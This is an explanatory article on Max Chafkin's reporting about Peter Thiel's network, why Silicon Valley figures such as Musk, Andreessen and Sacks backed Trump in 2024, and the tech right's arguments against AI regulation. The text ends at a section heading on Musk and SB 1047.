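# Max Chafkin on the tech right's political rise and its stance on AI regulation

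## Chafkin's account of Thiel and his network before 2024

Max Chafkin is an American journalist who covers Silicon Valley and its dealings with politics for Bloomberg Businessweek, where he has worked as a features editor, reporter and columnist. His best-known work is *The Contrarian* (2021), a biography of the investor Peter Thiel. He also appears on the Bloomberg podcasts *Elon, Inc.*, about Elon Musk and his companies, and *Everybody's Business*, a business chat show he hosts with Stacey Vanek-Smith.

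Much of Chafkin's reporting concerns the tech right, the technology investors and founders who support Donald Trump or the wider American right. In the dispute over artificial intelligence, "doomer" is a mostly dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and should be slowed or regulated. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and sees regulation as the greater danger. The idea of acceleration is older than the AI dispute. In Chicago Booth Review's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* (2025), the podcast hosts Bethany McLean and Luigi Zingales trace it to the philosopher Nick Land, who wanted to speed up technology and capitalism until they forced radical change on society.

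Chafkin says little about AI policy in his account of the years 2016 to 2022. He focuses on how Peter Thiel and the people around him gained a foothold in the Republican Party, and how one of them, JD Vance, reached the Senate.

### The PayPal Mafia

Thiel founded the payments company PayPal in 1998 with the programmer Max Levchin, merged it with a rival that Musk had started, and sold it to eBay in 2002 for $1.5 billion. He later co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, and became the first outside investor in Facebook. His former PayPal colleagues started or built up YouTube, Yelp, LinkedIn, Tesla and SpaceX. In 2007 Fortune magazine photographed a group of them dressed as gangsters under the headline "The PayPal Mafia", which became the group's lasting nickname.

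In WhoWhatWhy's *Peter Thiel Is the New Koch*, a 2021 interview, Chafkin described Thiel's network as a group of early PayPal executives, most of them Thiel's friends from Stanford University, who invest in one another's companies, pass employees between them and prize loyalty. By 2024, in Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Shift to the Right*, he was calling it a political network as well as a business one. In his account, the companies produce the money for Thiel's candidates and causes, and political allies can in turn deliver contracts, lighter regulation and lower taxes. Chafkin compares this arrangement to that of the Koch family, the industrialists who spent decades funding libertarian politics.

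The members of Thiel's network did not vote as a bloc. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a friend of Thiel's since college, is a major Democratic donor. In the Obama years, Musk presented Tesla as an environmental project and took a large government loan. Chafkin thinks they share the belief that founders should be in charge, grow their companies as fast as they can and break rules on the way. People in both parties could hold that belief.

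The right-wing part of Thiel's network is narrower than the PayPal group and older. He was in the habit of hiring and funding political allies before he made his fortune in technology. Moira Weigel, reviewing the biography in The New Republic in December 2021, traced this part of the network to The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper that Thiel co-founded in 1987 with grants from a national organisation that supported such papers on many campuses. David Sacks, a later editor, wrote a book with Thiel attacking multiculturalism at Stanford and then joined him at PayPal.

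### Thiel and Trump, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Thiel first favoured Senator Ted Cruz, according to The New York Review of Books, and became a Trump delegate once he saw that Trump would win the nomination. The choice still startled Silicon Valley, where about 140 executives signed an open letter against Trump. Thiel is a gay immigrant with two Stanford degrees, while Trump did not use email and was promising a crackdown on immigration.

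One of Chafkin's explanations for Thiel's support of Trump is Thiel's long-standing complaint that technological progress, computers aside, has slowed badly over the past fifty years. The slogan of Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, was "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a dig at Twitter. Thiel blames big business and government for the slowdown and looks to start-ups to bring back the science-fiction future that people expected when he was a boy. Chafkin sees this as a form of nostalgia, in which the good future lies in the past and someone has to recover it. He told Bloomberg that it amounts to a Silicon Valley version of "Make America Great Again". Thiel's speech at the 2016 Republican convention lends this reading some support. Thiel denied that Trump was suggesting a return to the past, but then said that Trump would "lead us back" to a bright future.

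The likeness is real but limited to form. Thiel mourns a lost pace of invention, and nothing in Trump's platform was obviously going to restore it. But the comparison explains how a technologist could recognize his own grievance in Trump's slogan. Thiel had been looking for a gloomy candidate since at least 2011, when, The New York Review of Books reports, he advised Mitt Romney that the most pessimistic contender would win.

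Chafkin has also given other reasons for Thiel's support of Trump, and he has not always ranked them the same way. In 2021 he told WhoWhatWhy that Thiel ultimately backed Trump because Trump would say things others wouldn't and attacked political correctness, as Thiel had since college. His September 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek article, adapted from the book, adds a financial motive. Thiel had used a Roth account, a tax-free retirement plan designed for people of ordinary means, to buy shares in his own start-ups for as little as a thousandth of a penny each. By the end of 2019 the account held $5 billion. Several longtime employees told Chafkin that fear of a change in the tax rules seemed to be part of why Thiel supported Trump. These motives are compatible, but only the stagnation argument is specific to technology.

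The decisive moment came in October 2016, when Thiel gave $1.25 million to support Trump. The Access Hollywood tape, on which Trump boasted of sexual assault, had been released days earlier, and other Republicans were distancing themselves from him. Thiel advised voters to take Trump "seriously, not literally". Chafkin thinks much of corporate America adopted that approach after Trump won.

Thiel's reward was a seat on the executive committee of the presidential transition, and on December 14, 2016 he brought the heads of the largest technology companies to the 25th floor of Trump Tower. Several of them grimaced in press photographs from the opening minutes. Chafkin reconstructed the rest of the meeting from notes and from five people familiar with it, but in his account nobody objected when Trump spoke of mass deportations. Tim Cook of Apple suggested separating border security from the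 issue of "talented people", and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman and a Democratic donor, proposed calling the immigration plan the U.S. Jobs Act. Several executives volunteered their own complaints about China. Steve Bannon, then Trump's strategist, marvelled to Chafkin that supposed enemies were "basically making a nationalistic case".

Thiel had chosen the guests by market value, with two exceptions, Musk and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. Thiel was a large shareholder in both SpaceX and Palantir. Palantir was then competing for an Army database contract with Raytheon, which was not represented at the meeting. In early 2019 the Army picked Palantir for work worth at least $800 million. Chafkin told WhoWhatWhy that nobody can draw a straight line from the meeting to the contracts. His caution is warranted, because a federal judge had ordered the Army to give Palantir proper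 consideration before Trump was elected, and the Army had soldiers judge prototypes from both companies. Karp called the suggestion of favouritism "completely and utterly ludicrous".

Thiel did worse as a political operator. He put forward about 150 names for senior jobs and placed roughly a dozen. His candidates included two climate-change sceptics for science adviser. He also proposed the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan to head the Food and Drug Administration, though Srinivasan seemed to doubt that the agency should exist. Bannon, Thiel's main link to the president, had left the administration by August 2017.

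Chafkin describes Trump's first term as one of much noise and little action for the tech industry as a whole. Trump started a trade war with China, but Apple won exemptions from it. He denounced social media companies at White House events, but Chafkin says nothing followed. Share prices rose, and Chafkin concluded that Trump "essentially left these guys alone". That is fair for most of the term, but it omits late 2020, when the Justice Department sued Google and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook for abusing monopoly power. Palantir also wanted the government's business rather than to be left alone.

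In 2020 Thiel neither endorsed Trump nor criticised him in public. In private he called the White House "the S.S. Minnow", after the wrecked boat in the comedy Gilligan's Island. Chafkin thought Thiel was hedging. In a 2022 interview with The New Republic, he said that Thiel's affinity was for Trumpism more than for Trump, and that the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 had given Thiel an opportunity, because other rich donors were backing away while the voters stayed.

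### Vance's route to the Senate

Vance first encountered Thiel in 2011, when Thiel gave a talk at Yale Law School about the emptiness of competing for prestige in a stagnating society. *He Hates Democracy and Wants To Cheat Death* (Silverman, 2024) quotes Vance as later calling the talk "the most significant moment" of his time at Yale. Thiel endorsed Vance's 2016 memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*, and hired him at Mithril Capital, one of his venture firms. Chafkin stresses how short that job was, and Vance had not had a long career in technology when he entered politics.

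He then co-founded his own firm, Narya, to invest in Midwestern start-ups. Fortune (2024) reports that it raised more than $93 million from Thiel, Schmidt and other prominent investors. Chafkin says Thiel's contribution was very important to the firm's survival.

Vance's past criticism of Trump was his obstacle in a Republican primary. He had promoted the memoir as a Trump critic, and after the Access Hollywood tape he had warned fellow Christians on Twitter against making excuses for him. In early 2021 he declared himself a convert to Trump's cause on a podcast hosted by Sebastian Gorka, a former Trump adviser. He deleted the old posts, and Thiel took him to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, to introduce him and help repair the damage. In March a political action committee announced that Thiel had pledged $10 million to support a Vance candidacy, a sum that eventually reached $15 million.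 Chafkin told Bloomberg in 2024 that without this money Vance would not have become a senator or a vice-presidential candidate.

That claim is plausible for the primary, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Blake Masters, Thiel's longtime aide and the co-author of his business book, ran for the Senate in Arizona the same year with Trump's endorsement and a $10 million commitment from Thiel, and lost the general election. By then Thiel had refused a request from Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, to put more money behind Vance. Chafkin read the refusal as venture-capital practice, in which an investor buys in early, when the risk is high and the price is low, and lets later investors pay for the rest.

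Silverman credits *The Contrarian* with describing Vance and Masters as "extensions" of Thiel, who was Vance's patron. The wording comes from a 2021 Politico interview, *The Black Box of Peter Thiel's Beliefs*, in which Chafkin called the two men "ideologically just extensions of him". He hedged this with "in some sense", and began the same sentence by saying that Thiel was not telling them what to think. In his Businessweek article, Chafkin made a milder claim about their platforms, writing that Masters's, like Vance's, "reads like an extension of Thiel's worldview".

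In 2024 Chafkin remarked that Vance had an intellectual life of his own. This is consistent with the word "extension" if it refers to a dependence that works without orders, which Chafkin had already described. He told The New Republic that Thiel's circle resembles "the court of a king", in which people audition for money by guessing what will please Thiel. His example was Vance's support for cryptocurrency, an odd cause for an Ohio populist. Chafkin guessed that Thiel had probably never asked for it. Vance could read widely, think for himself and still arrive at positions Thiel liked. He also took ideas from others in Thiel's circle. In 2021 he cited Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace American democracy with a kind of chief executive and whom Chafkin's book calls the house political philosopher of the "Thielverse".

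Taken literally, though, "ideologically just extensions" overstates how closely the two candidates matched Thiel. In October 2016 Thiel responded to the same tape with a donation and Vance with a rebuke, and Vance took more than four years to come round to Thiel's position. Chafkin told Politico in the same conversation that he doubted whether Thiel had a coherent ideology at all, so it is unclear what the candidates were extending. The 2024 remark describes Vance better, while the 2021 phrase is accurate mainly about his platform and funding.

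### The dispute over Thiel's influence

The most serious criticism of the biography raises the same difficulty. Chafkin had only off-the-record conversations with Thiel and relied on some 150 people who knew him. The New York Times called the result "judicious", but in February 2022 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books accused Chafkin of "cheap psychologizing", for example by tracing Thiel's contrarianism to childhood bullying, and found him hard to trust on how much Thiel had caused. The book treats the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, as part of Thiel's rise, though the only link was a Palantir employee who had suggested the method. It offers "scant support" for the claim that Thiel planted seeds of the January 6 riot. The reviewer thought Chafkin was struggling towards a better idea, that Thiel says openly what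 much of Silicon Valley already believes.

Chafkin seems not to have answered the review directly, but he had faced both complaints a few months earlier. In Newcomer's *The Contradictarian (w/ Max Chafkin)* (2021), one of the hosts doubted that Thiel was as important as the press made out. Chafkin conceded that Thiel's successes are sometimes overplayed and that his political operation was disorganised, but maintained that Thiel was the most important cultural influence on Silicon Valley. He also warned against psychologising, pointing out that Thiel's student provocations were a normal way to get a job in the Republican Party of the 1980s.

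The examples make Weigel's defence of the book more persuasive than Chafkin's own. She thinks Thiel matters for the people he connects, whatever one makes of his ideas, and those connections are what Chafkin documents best. Vance's career is the clearest case, since Thiel supplied a job, a fund, an introduction and a campaign. It is much harder to show that Thiel changed the minds of investors who owed him nothing, and many of them moved to supporting Trump in the 2024 campaign while Thiel declined to donate.

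## Why Silicon Valley figures backed Trump in 2024

The endorsements came in quick succession. On July 13, 2024, a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him within an hour. Silverman (2024) noted in *It's Official* that as late as March, Musk had promised not to directly support any candidate. On July 15, Trump named Vance as his running mate. Musk, who had reportedly lobbied for Vance in private, wrote on X that the ticket "Resounds with victory". A partner at Thiel's Founders Fund celebrated "a former tech VC [venture capitalist] in the White House".

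The next day Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture firm named after them, released a 90-minute podcast explaining why they too would back Trump. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported that their main complaints about Biden concerned taxes, crypto and AI. Andreessen's "final straw" was a proposal to tax households worth more than $100 million 25% a year on unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets they have not yet sold. A founder's wealth is mostly shares in a company that few people can buy into, so Andreessen argued that founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies to pay the tax.

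The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk would give $45 million a month to America PAC, a new super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign but may not donate to the candidate. On July 22 Musk told the commentator Jordan Peterson, "I am not donating $45 million a month to Trump" (Roytburg, 2024, *Elon Musk denies reported $45 million a month pledge to Trump*). He wrote in a post that he was giving "at a much lower level" (quoted in The Express Tribune, 2024, *Elon Musk denies $45 million monthly donation to pro-Trump PAC*).

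That may have been true in July, but by election day Musk had given more than the $180 million that the reported pledge of $45 million a month would have required over four months. According to federal filings covered in the Daily Herald's *Elon Musk spent $277 million backing Trump and other Republicans, filings show* (2024), he spent $232 million on Trump and other Republicans before November 5. Wright and Leeds-Matthews reported in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* that his total for the whole election passed $290 million.

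### The grievances Chafkin named

Chafkin explained this in two long interviews that month, one on Bloomberg's Big Take podcast on July 18 and one with Business Insider. He told Business Insider that, as a rule, he tries money first as an explanation. Two of the grievances he described to Bloomberg are plainly about money.

Many of the investors who backed Trump had put enormous sums into cryptocurrency companies. Under Biden, the government brought criminal cases against several prominent crypto figures and many civil cases. Chafkin said people in the business felt that the administration had "essentially gone to war against crypto". The industry's political spending supports his account. By mid-July, Fairshake, a political action committee funded by crypto companies and by investors including Andreessen Horowitz, had raised about $177.8 million, which Silverman put within a million dollars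 of the largest such committee in the country. Fairshake backed crypto-friendly politicians rather than Trump himself, so its budget is better evidence of the industry's grievance than of loyalty to him. Hetzner notes, as Andreessen and Horowitz did not, that the scrutiny followed the industry's own failures, above all the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX.

The other financial grievance Chafkin identified was antitrust enforcement. Venture capitalists often make their money when a large company buys one of their start-ups. Chafkin said that a more aggressive Federal Trade Commission had made the big technology companies wary of large acquisitions, and that the market for such deals had cooled. This complaint was hard to reconcile with the donors' other statements, because no antitrust policy will satisfy an investor who wants Google as a buyer but fears it as a competitor. Andreessen and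 Horowitz presented themselves as champions of "Little Tech" against the giants, and Vance's hostility to big technology companies had pleased some people in the start-up world.

Chafkin cited Biden's manner as well as these policies. Obama had talked up technology as a source of national growth, whereas Biden was not "as solicitous of these guys". Chafkin regards venture capital as "a vibes business", run on gut feeling, and he thinks its investors judge politicians the same way. The economist Paul Krugman has noticed a similar touchiness in finance. In a conversation with Silverman about Silverman's book *Gilded Rage* (Krugman, 2025), he recalled how enraged bailed-out financiers were when Obama used the words "fat cats".

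Chafkin did not list AI regulation among the grievances in either interview, and on the podcast he also did not mention the proposed tax on unrealised gains. Both complaints were public by then. Andreessen and Horowitz had attacked Biden's AI plans two days before the podcast appeared, and in June a profile of Sacks carried by BNN Bloomberg (2024) had listed AI regulation with antitrust and crypto among the industry's complaints about Biden.

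After the election, Chafkin and Dana Hull wrote in Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Has a New Project to Run* (2024) that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seemed to want lenient AI regulation from Trump. But Altman appears there among the executives courting the winner, so the article does not present AI policy as a cause of the July endorsements. Chafkin's July list was incomplete, at least for Andreessen.

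### Why the donors went public

The Capitol riot had seemed to make Trump toxic even to hard-headed executives, and complaints about Biden do not explain why rich people were later willing to support him publicly. Chafkin argues that donors noticed Republican voters had stayed with Trump. Several of Trump's candidates lost in the 2022 midterm elections, but the campaign made it clear that he controlled the party, and Chafkin says donors grew more comfortable with him from then on. Chafkin told Business Insider that they were no longer embarrassed.

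That July, Sacks listed technology figures who now backed Trump, then wrote "Come on in" and "The water's warm". There was still some embarrassment, since Horowitz used the podcast to apologise to his mother.

Chafkin also told Business Insider that a looser labour market meant chief executives no longer had to fear how their staff would react. Technology workers lean Democratic, and while companies were competing hard for engineers, an executive risked losing some by publicly supporting Trump. The explanation is reasonable for Musk, who runs several large companies. It is weaker for the others who endorsed Trump that month, because most were investors, who employ far fewer people. The executives with the largest workforces, at companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, did not endorse anyone.

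Chafkin also cites imitation of Musk as a cause. America PAC's donors included Ken Howery, an early PayPal executive, and Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, and Fortune (2024) described leading donors to the group as members of Musk's social circle. But the timing limits how much imitation can explain. Doug Leone, also of Sequoia, announced his support for Trump about six weeks before Musk endorsed him, and Sacks was already leading the pro-Trump camp in June. If Leone and Sacks were following Musk, they were following his posts on X, which had moved to the right long before he endorsed anyone.

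### Libertarians, populists and the liberal image

Chafkin told Bloomberg that the stereotype of a liberal Silicon Valley was simply wrong, and he does not accept that the industry suddenly turned right. Silicon Valley began as a group of military contractors, and its politics were for a long time fairly libertarian, favouring low taxes, immigration and limited government. Democrats and Republicans could both compete for people with those views. Silverman gives much the same history. He told Krugman that early chip makers supplied the Minuteman nuclear missile, and that the liberal, countercultural Valley looks like "a middle period" between two very different ones.

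In Chafkin's view, the kind of conservatism on offer had changed. In Michigan Public's *Five things to know about J.D. Vance's ties to tech billionaires* (2024), an NPR report, he said that many men who had "previously identified as libertarian" were remaking themselves as right-wing populists, with Vance as a leading example. Libertarians want a small state, whereas right-wing populists set the people against elites and will use state power in that fight.

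In the same report, the economist Samuel Hammond explained how billionaires could see themselves as populists. They opposed the elite behind "government by managers" and wanted entrepreneurs to govern instead. But they had adopted populism's enemies more than its policies, and their demands remained largely libertarian. Musk told Peterson he wanted freedom from "as much government intervention as possible", and Andreessen's main complaint was about a tax.

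Chafkin also told NPR that Vance's technology-friendly policies were "secondary to the identity piece", meaning the donors' feeling that Vance was one of them. This is hard to reconcile with looking first for a financial motive, unless that rule is only a starting point. Musk is the difficult case, because he had grown rich on government contracts and electric-car subsidies and then backed a candidate who opposed electric cars, an irony Walker (2026) notes in *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, a review of Silverman's book.

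Musk's bet on Trump paid off at first, as Tesla's market value rose 25% in the three days after the election. Chafkin and Hull listed other possible rewards, including contracts for missions to Mars, favourable rules for self-driving taxis and a share of a $42.5 billion rural broadband programme for Musk's satellite service. They thought several of these speculative and warned that Tesla's buyers were often centrists worried about the climate. The reasons Musk gave Peterson were mostly not commercial. He said that the Democrats had become the party of censorship and complained about a Justice Department lawsuit accusing SpaceX of discouraging refugees and asylum seekers from applying for jobs.

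### How much of the industry moved

In the summer of 2024, The Intercept (2024) wrote that "Silicon Valley has gone MAGA", and Silverman wrote that it was now "fully MAGA-pilled". Chafkin was more careful, warning NPR against generalizing and saying only that the industry's existing right wing had been "activated" and talked into giving money.

He was right about the number of people. The New York Review of Books counted about a dozen high-ranking figures besides Musk who had declared support for Trump. In a reader survey by The Information, a technology news site, nearly 60% of respondents planned to vote for Biden, although readers who choose to answer a survey are not a fair sample of the industry.

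The timing also made Trump's support in Silicon Valley look stronger than it was. CNN's *A rash of tech billionaires are pivoting to Trump* (2024) reported that some large Democratic donors had stopped giving while the party argued over replacing Biden, and Chafkin spoke to NPR and Bloomberg during that pause. Soon after Biden withdrew on July 21, Reed Hastings of Netflix, former Facebook executive Sheryl Sandberg and investor Ron Conway backed Kamala Harris (Michigan Public, 2024). On July 24, Fortune (2024) judged that reports of a Republican stronghold in Silicon Valley "have been exaggerated".

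"Activated" describes some of these figures less accurately. Andreessen, Sacks and Maguire had all supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to Fortune (2024). Sacks was a campus conservative in the 1990s, so joining Trump's camp could have been a return to old loyalties. Andreessen had historically supported Democrats and changed sides.

The shift was far larger in dollars, but Musk accounted for much of it. In an early filing, America PAC reported raising a little over $8 million from a group that included Leone, the crypto investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Musk later gave far more than that. The New Republic's *Silicon Valley's Selfish Embrace of Trump* points out that he had put nothing into the 2020 presidential race. The 2024 totals therefore reflect Musk's decision more than opinion in the industry.

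### Silverman's rival explanation

Most of the grievances Chafkin lists date from Biden's presidency. Silverman's account starts earlier and gives less weight to regulation. He told Krugman that journalists began to cover the industry more critically after the 2016 election, and that executives who were used to admiration resented it. The pandemic and the social upheavals of 2020 then provoked a strong reaction. In 2021 and 2022, Sacks was heavily involved in the successful campaign to recall San Francisco's reformist district attorney, Chesa Boudin, and called it a model for the rest of the country.

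The Bulwark's *Why Our Tech Overlords Took a Hard Right Turn*, another review of the book, also describes a foreign influence. Silverman argues that venture capitalists who took Saudi investment saw the crown prince as a ruler who governed much as they ran their companies.

This chronology explains Sacks and Musk better than Chafkin's list does. Sacks's opposition to a district attorney had nothing to do with merger reviews, and Musk's anger over what he calls the "woke mind virus", which Silverman connects with Musk's child coming out as transgender, had little to do with Biden's regulators. Still, the two accounts overlap. Chafkin had traced Thiel's politics back to his student days, and he also thought that comfort with Trump had been growing since 2022. The accounts differ mainly over why later supporters came to back Trump.

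Silverman also says these men had "thrived under Republican and Democratic presidents alike", which would make their complaints about Biden look like a pretext. The wealth figures seem to support him. According to Accounting Today's *American 'oligarchy' decried by Biden gained $1.5T in his term*, the technology billionaires on Bloomberg's index nearly doubled their combined fortunes under Biden, to more than $2 trillion. Musk's fortune rose from barely $100 billion on election day 2020 to $450 billion in January 2025.

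Musk's gain is weaker evidence than it looks. His fortune had already doubled by the time Biden took office, and Chafkin and Hull put it at just over $300 billion after a $50 billion jump in the three days following Trump's victory. It had therefore grown by only about $50 billion between Biden's inauguration and the 2024 election. The index is also a poor measure of how the investors Chafkin had in mind were doing. Their business depended on selling start-ups and on the price of crypto, and it could suffer even while shares in the largest companies rose sharply.

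Silverman makes the more original suggestion that some of the donors were afraid of legal trouble. He told Krugman that before the election many investigations involved these men or their investments, and that some of them turned to Trump out of ideology "but also self-preservation". He cited Musk's half-joking remark to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would go to prison if Harris won, and Trump's later comment to a group of crypto investors, "you were in so much trouble". Chafkin had mentioned the crypto prosecutions as a business grievance, while Silverman treats legal danger as a personal motive that extended well beyond crypto.

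### The forecast

When the host of the Big Take podcast asked what the donors expected in return for their money, Chafkin answered, "They want to be left alone." He based this on Trump's first term, when the president had threatened technology companies and then mostly left them alone. That same week, share prices had dropped after Trump's remarks to Bloomberg Businessweek alarmed investors in chip companies, and economists were warning about his other proposals. Chafkin thought the donors discounted all of this, following Thiel's 2016 advice not to take Trump literally.

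The forecast fits an investor who wanted prosecutors to drop crypto cases or regulators to approve a merger with little scrutiny. It fits Musk much less well, because he is a defence contractor, as Chafkin noted in the same answer, and nearly all the rewards that Chafkin and Hull listed in November required the government to act on his behalf. The crypto investors also wanted more than to be left alone. Trump had promised a national Bitcoin reserve, and Vance was circulating a draft bill that one lobbyist considered almost too friendly to the industry.

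## The tech right's case against AI regulation and "doomers"

AI regulation became a grievance in Silicon Valley later than crypto enforcement or antitrust. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, legislators began discussing rules for such systems, and in June 2023 Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, warning against such rules. Fortune (2023) reported that the debate over guardrails, the limits developers place on what a chatbot will say, reminded him of content moderation on social media, where he thought governments and activists had also imposed their views. Later that month he told an interviewer that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels. Fortune (2023) noted that his only request was that the interview stay off partisan politics.

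A year later, AI policy was a partisan issue. Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and in their July 2024 platform Republicans promised to repeal it, arguing that it hindered innovation and advanced "Radical Leftwing ideas". They would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* recounts that Andreessen and Horowitz's podcast endorsing Trump that month included a reading of this plank.

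The plank appealed to investors who disliked regulation and to conservatives who disliked content moderation. Andreessen was in both camps. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, an interview after the election, he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media.

Chafkin seems to have said almost nothing in public about AI regulation, AI safety or doomers. His podcasts mostly cover AI as a business story. In 2025, episodes of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Everybody's Business* covered the damage a collapse in AI investment might do and Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China. On Bloomberg's *Live from San Francisco*, an episode of *Elon, Inc.*, he and his colleagues discussed where Musk has and hasn't innovated in AI. This section applies Chafkin's rule of looking first for a financial motive to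 Andreessen, Thiel and Musk, but the conclusions are not his.

### Andreessen and the White House meeting

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen argued that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so slowing its development is "a form of murder". The argument has some force for a medical tool that works and is waiting for approval. As a general case against regulation, it is incomplete because it leaves out any deaths that faulty or misused systems would cause. Jones (2023) called the document a "hallucination of a manifesto" in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*.

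Andreessen's argument works only if safety rules would slow AI down. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, argued in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that the right rules can speed a technology up. Frequent crashes put people off the early railways, he said, and air brakes and better signalling then helped the network to grow. Klein offered nuclear power as a counterexample. Its advocates think regulation largely stifled it after a few frightening accidents, most of which killed few people.

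Andreessen also accused some of those asking for rules of being "bootleggers", as Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*. The term comes from an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted alcohol banned and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere doomers, and the bootleggers are large AI companies that want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Altman was a plausible example, since he had suggested to the Senate in May 2023 that the government license the most powerful models. By July 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Andreessen and Horowitz were warning of an "OPEC of AI", after the oil exporters' cartel.

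Andreessen says a visit to Washington in May 2024 confirmed the danger. In a recording Klein played on his show, he said senior White House staff had told him and Horowitz that AI would be left to two or three large companies under direct government control. "There will be no startups," he recalled them saying. He also said officials had flatly told the pair not to fund AI start-ups (TechCrunch, 2024). When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked what you do after such a meeting, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" (Washington Examiner, *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*).

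Buchanan told Klein that he had met Andreessen once, but did not confirm that it was on this occasion. He remembered Andreessen raising concerns about start-ups and competitiveness. He did not expressly deny the remarks but pointed to the administration's record. Biden's order had a long section on competition, and its purchasing rules encouraged agencies to buy AI from a wide range of vendors. In July 2024 the administration published a report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found no evidence yet that would justify restricting them. Buchanan said the closest the administration came to regulation was requiring the top few labs to share their safety test results.

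Altman also denied hearing of any such plan in his meetings with the administration, according to TechCrunch, though his company would presumably have been one of the few companies it favoured.

Andreessen may have mistaken a forecast for a plan. Buchanan believes that the cost of building frontier models pushes the industry towards big companies, and an official who said so bluntly could have sounded threatening to an investor in start-ups. Klein suggested that the misunderstanding could also have come from an argument he had heard from people in AI safety, though not necessarily from Biden's officials. They argued that governments would eventually have to control the most powerful models and stop their weights from circulating freely. Whatever someone said in the meeting, the July report on open-weight models argued against such restrictions.

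The meeting also explains less than Andreessen suggested to Rogan. He had already opposed AI regulation for almost a year before the meeting, and in July 2024 he called the proposed tax on unrealised gains his "final straw". At most, the meeting helped turn an opinion he already held into a reason to back a candidate.

Andreessen's financial interests explain his position fairly well. His firm had invested in AI companies including Musk's xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, and it could not have kept backing AI start-ups if the government allowed none. He also sits on the board of Meta, and Techdirt thinks this makes his championing of "Little Tech" unconvincing. Techdirt's own explanation is that he and Horowitz wanted access and power. In the recording Klein played, Andreessen complained that nobody could get a meeting with Biden, which gives this explanation some support. None of this shows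 that he is insincere. His convictions and his investments favour the same policy, so we can't tell from his support for it which matters more to him.

### Thiel, world government and the Antichrist

Thiel once helped fund the research he now attacks. In the 2000s he was an early donor to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky studied how to keep a superhuman AI from harming people. In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false messiah of Christian prophecy who deceives the world before the Second Coming. Reason (2025) quotes him as calling Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because they "argue for world government to stop science".

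Thiel agrees with the doomers that modern technology could cause a catastrophe, and he thinks frightened people will want protection. In his view, because any country can develop a dangerous technology, a ban would have to apply everywhere, and a government strong enough to enforce it would leave dissenters nowhere to go. He therefore expects the Antichrist to gain power by promising safety. In earlier centuries, he argues, the Antichrist might have resembled Dr. Strangelove, the mad scientist in Stanley Kubrick's film, but today it would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

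Some doomers do want what Thiel is describing. Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, backed by force if necessary. But countries can limit a technology by treaty without forming a world government, as they have done with nuclear weapons, and a state law requiring safety tests is even further from world government. Reason also mentions the columnist Ross Douthat's awkward suggestion to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology.

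Other readers disagree about how seriously to take Thiel's theory of the Antichrist. Arc summed it up as the claim that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Thiel. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale defends it as the kind of rough model people use to think about hard subjects, which starts out wrong and improves with practice. That defence would be stronger if Thiel had said what might prove him wrong.

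Chafkin covered the subject just before the lectures, in Bloomberg Businessweek's September 9 newsletter, *Peter Thiel Tries On the Antichrist for Size* (2025), and in an episode that month of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Everybody's Business*, *Where Did the 1,000,000 Jobs Go?* According to its description, the episode covered Thiel's influence, the mixture of "technology, money and ideology" around him, and why he was "suddenly so interested in the 'antichrist'", but the description doesn't include Chafkin's answer.

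Thiel had already discussed the Antichrist in 2024, in a two-part interview for the Hoover Institution. In the first part, he returned to his old complaint about stagnation, saying that narrow experts hide it by praising their own work, like the cancer researchers who keep promising a cure within five years. The Antichrist theory extends that complaint, since a worldwide ban on AI would make the stagnation permanent.

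Conviction explains this better than a financial motive, which explains little of it. Thiel's investments may well benefit from light regulation, but lectures on biblical prophecy are an odd way to lobby for it. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated them near the Vatican in March 2026, to institutional pushback, and has co-written two essays on the theme for First Things, a journal read by conservative Catholics. His fear of stagnation also connects his early slogan about flying cars to his present theology, which counts against Chafkin's doubt in 2021 that he had a coherent ideology.

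### Musk and SB 1047

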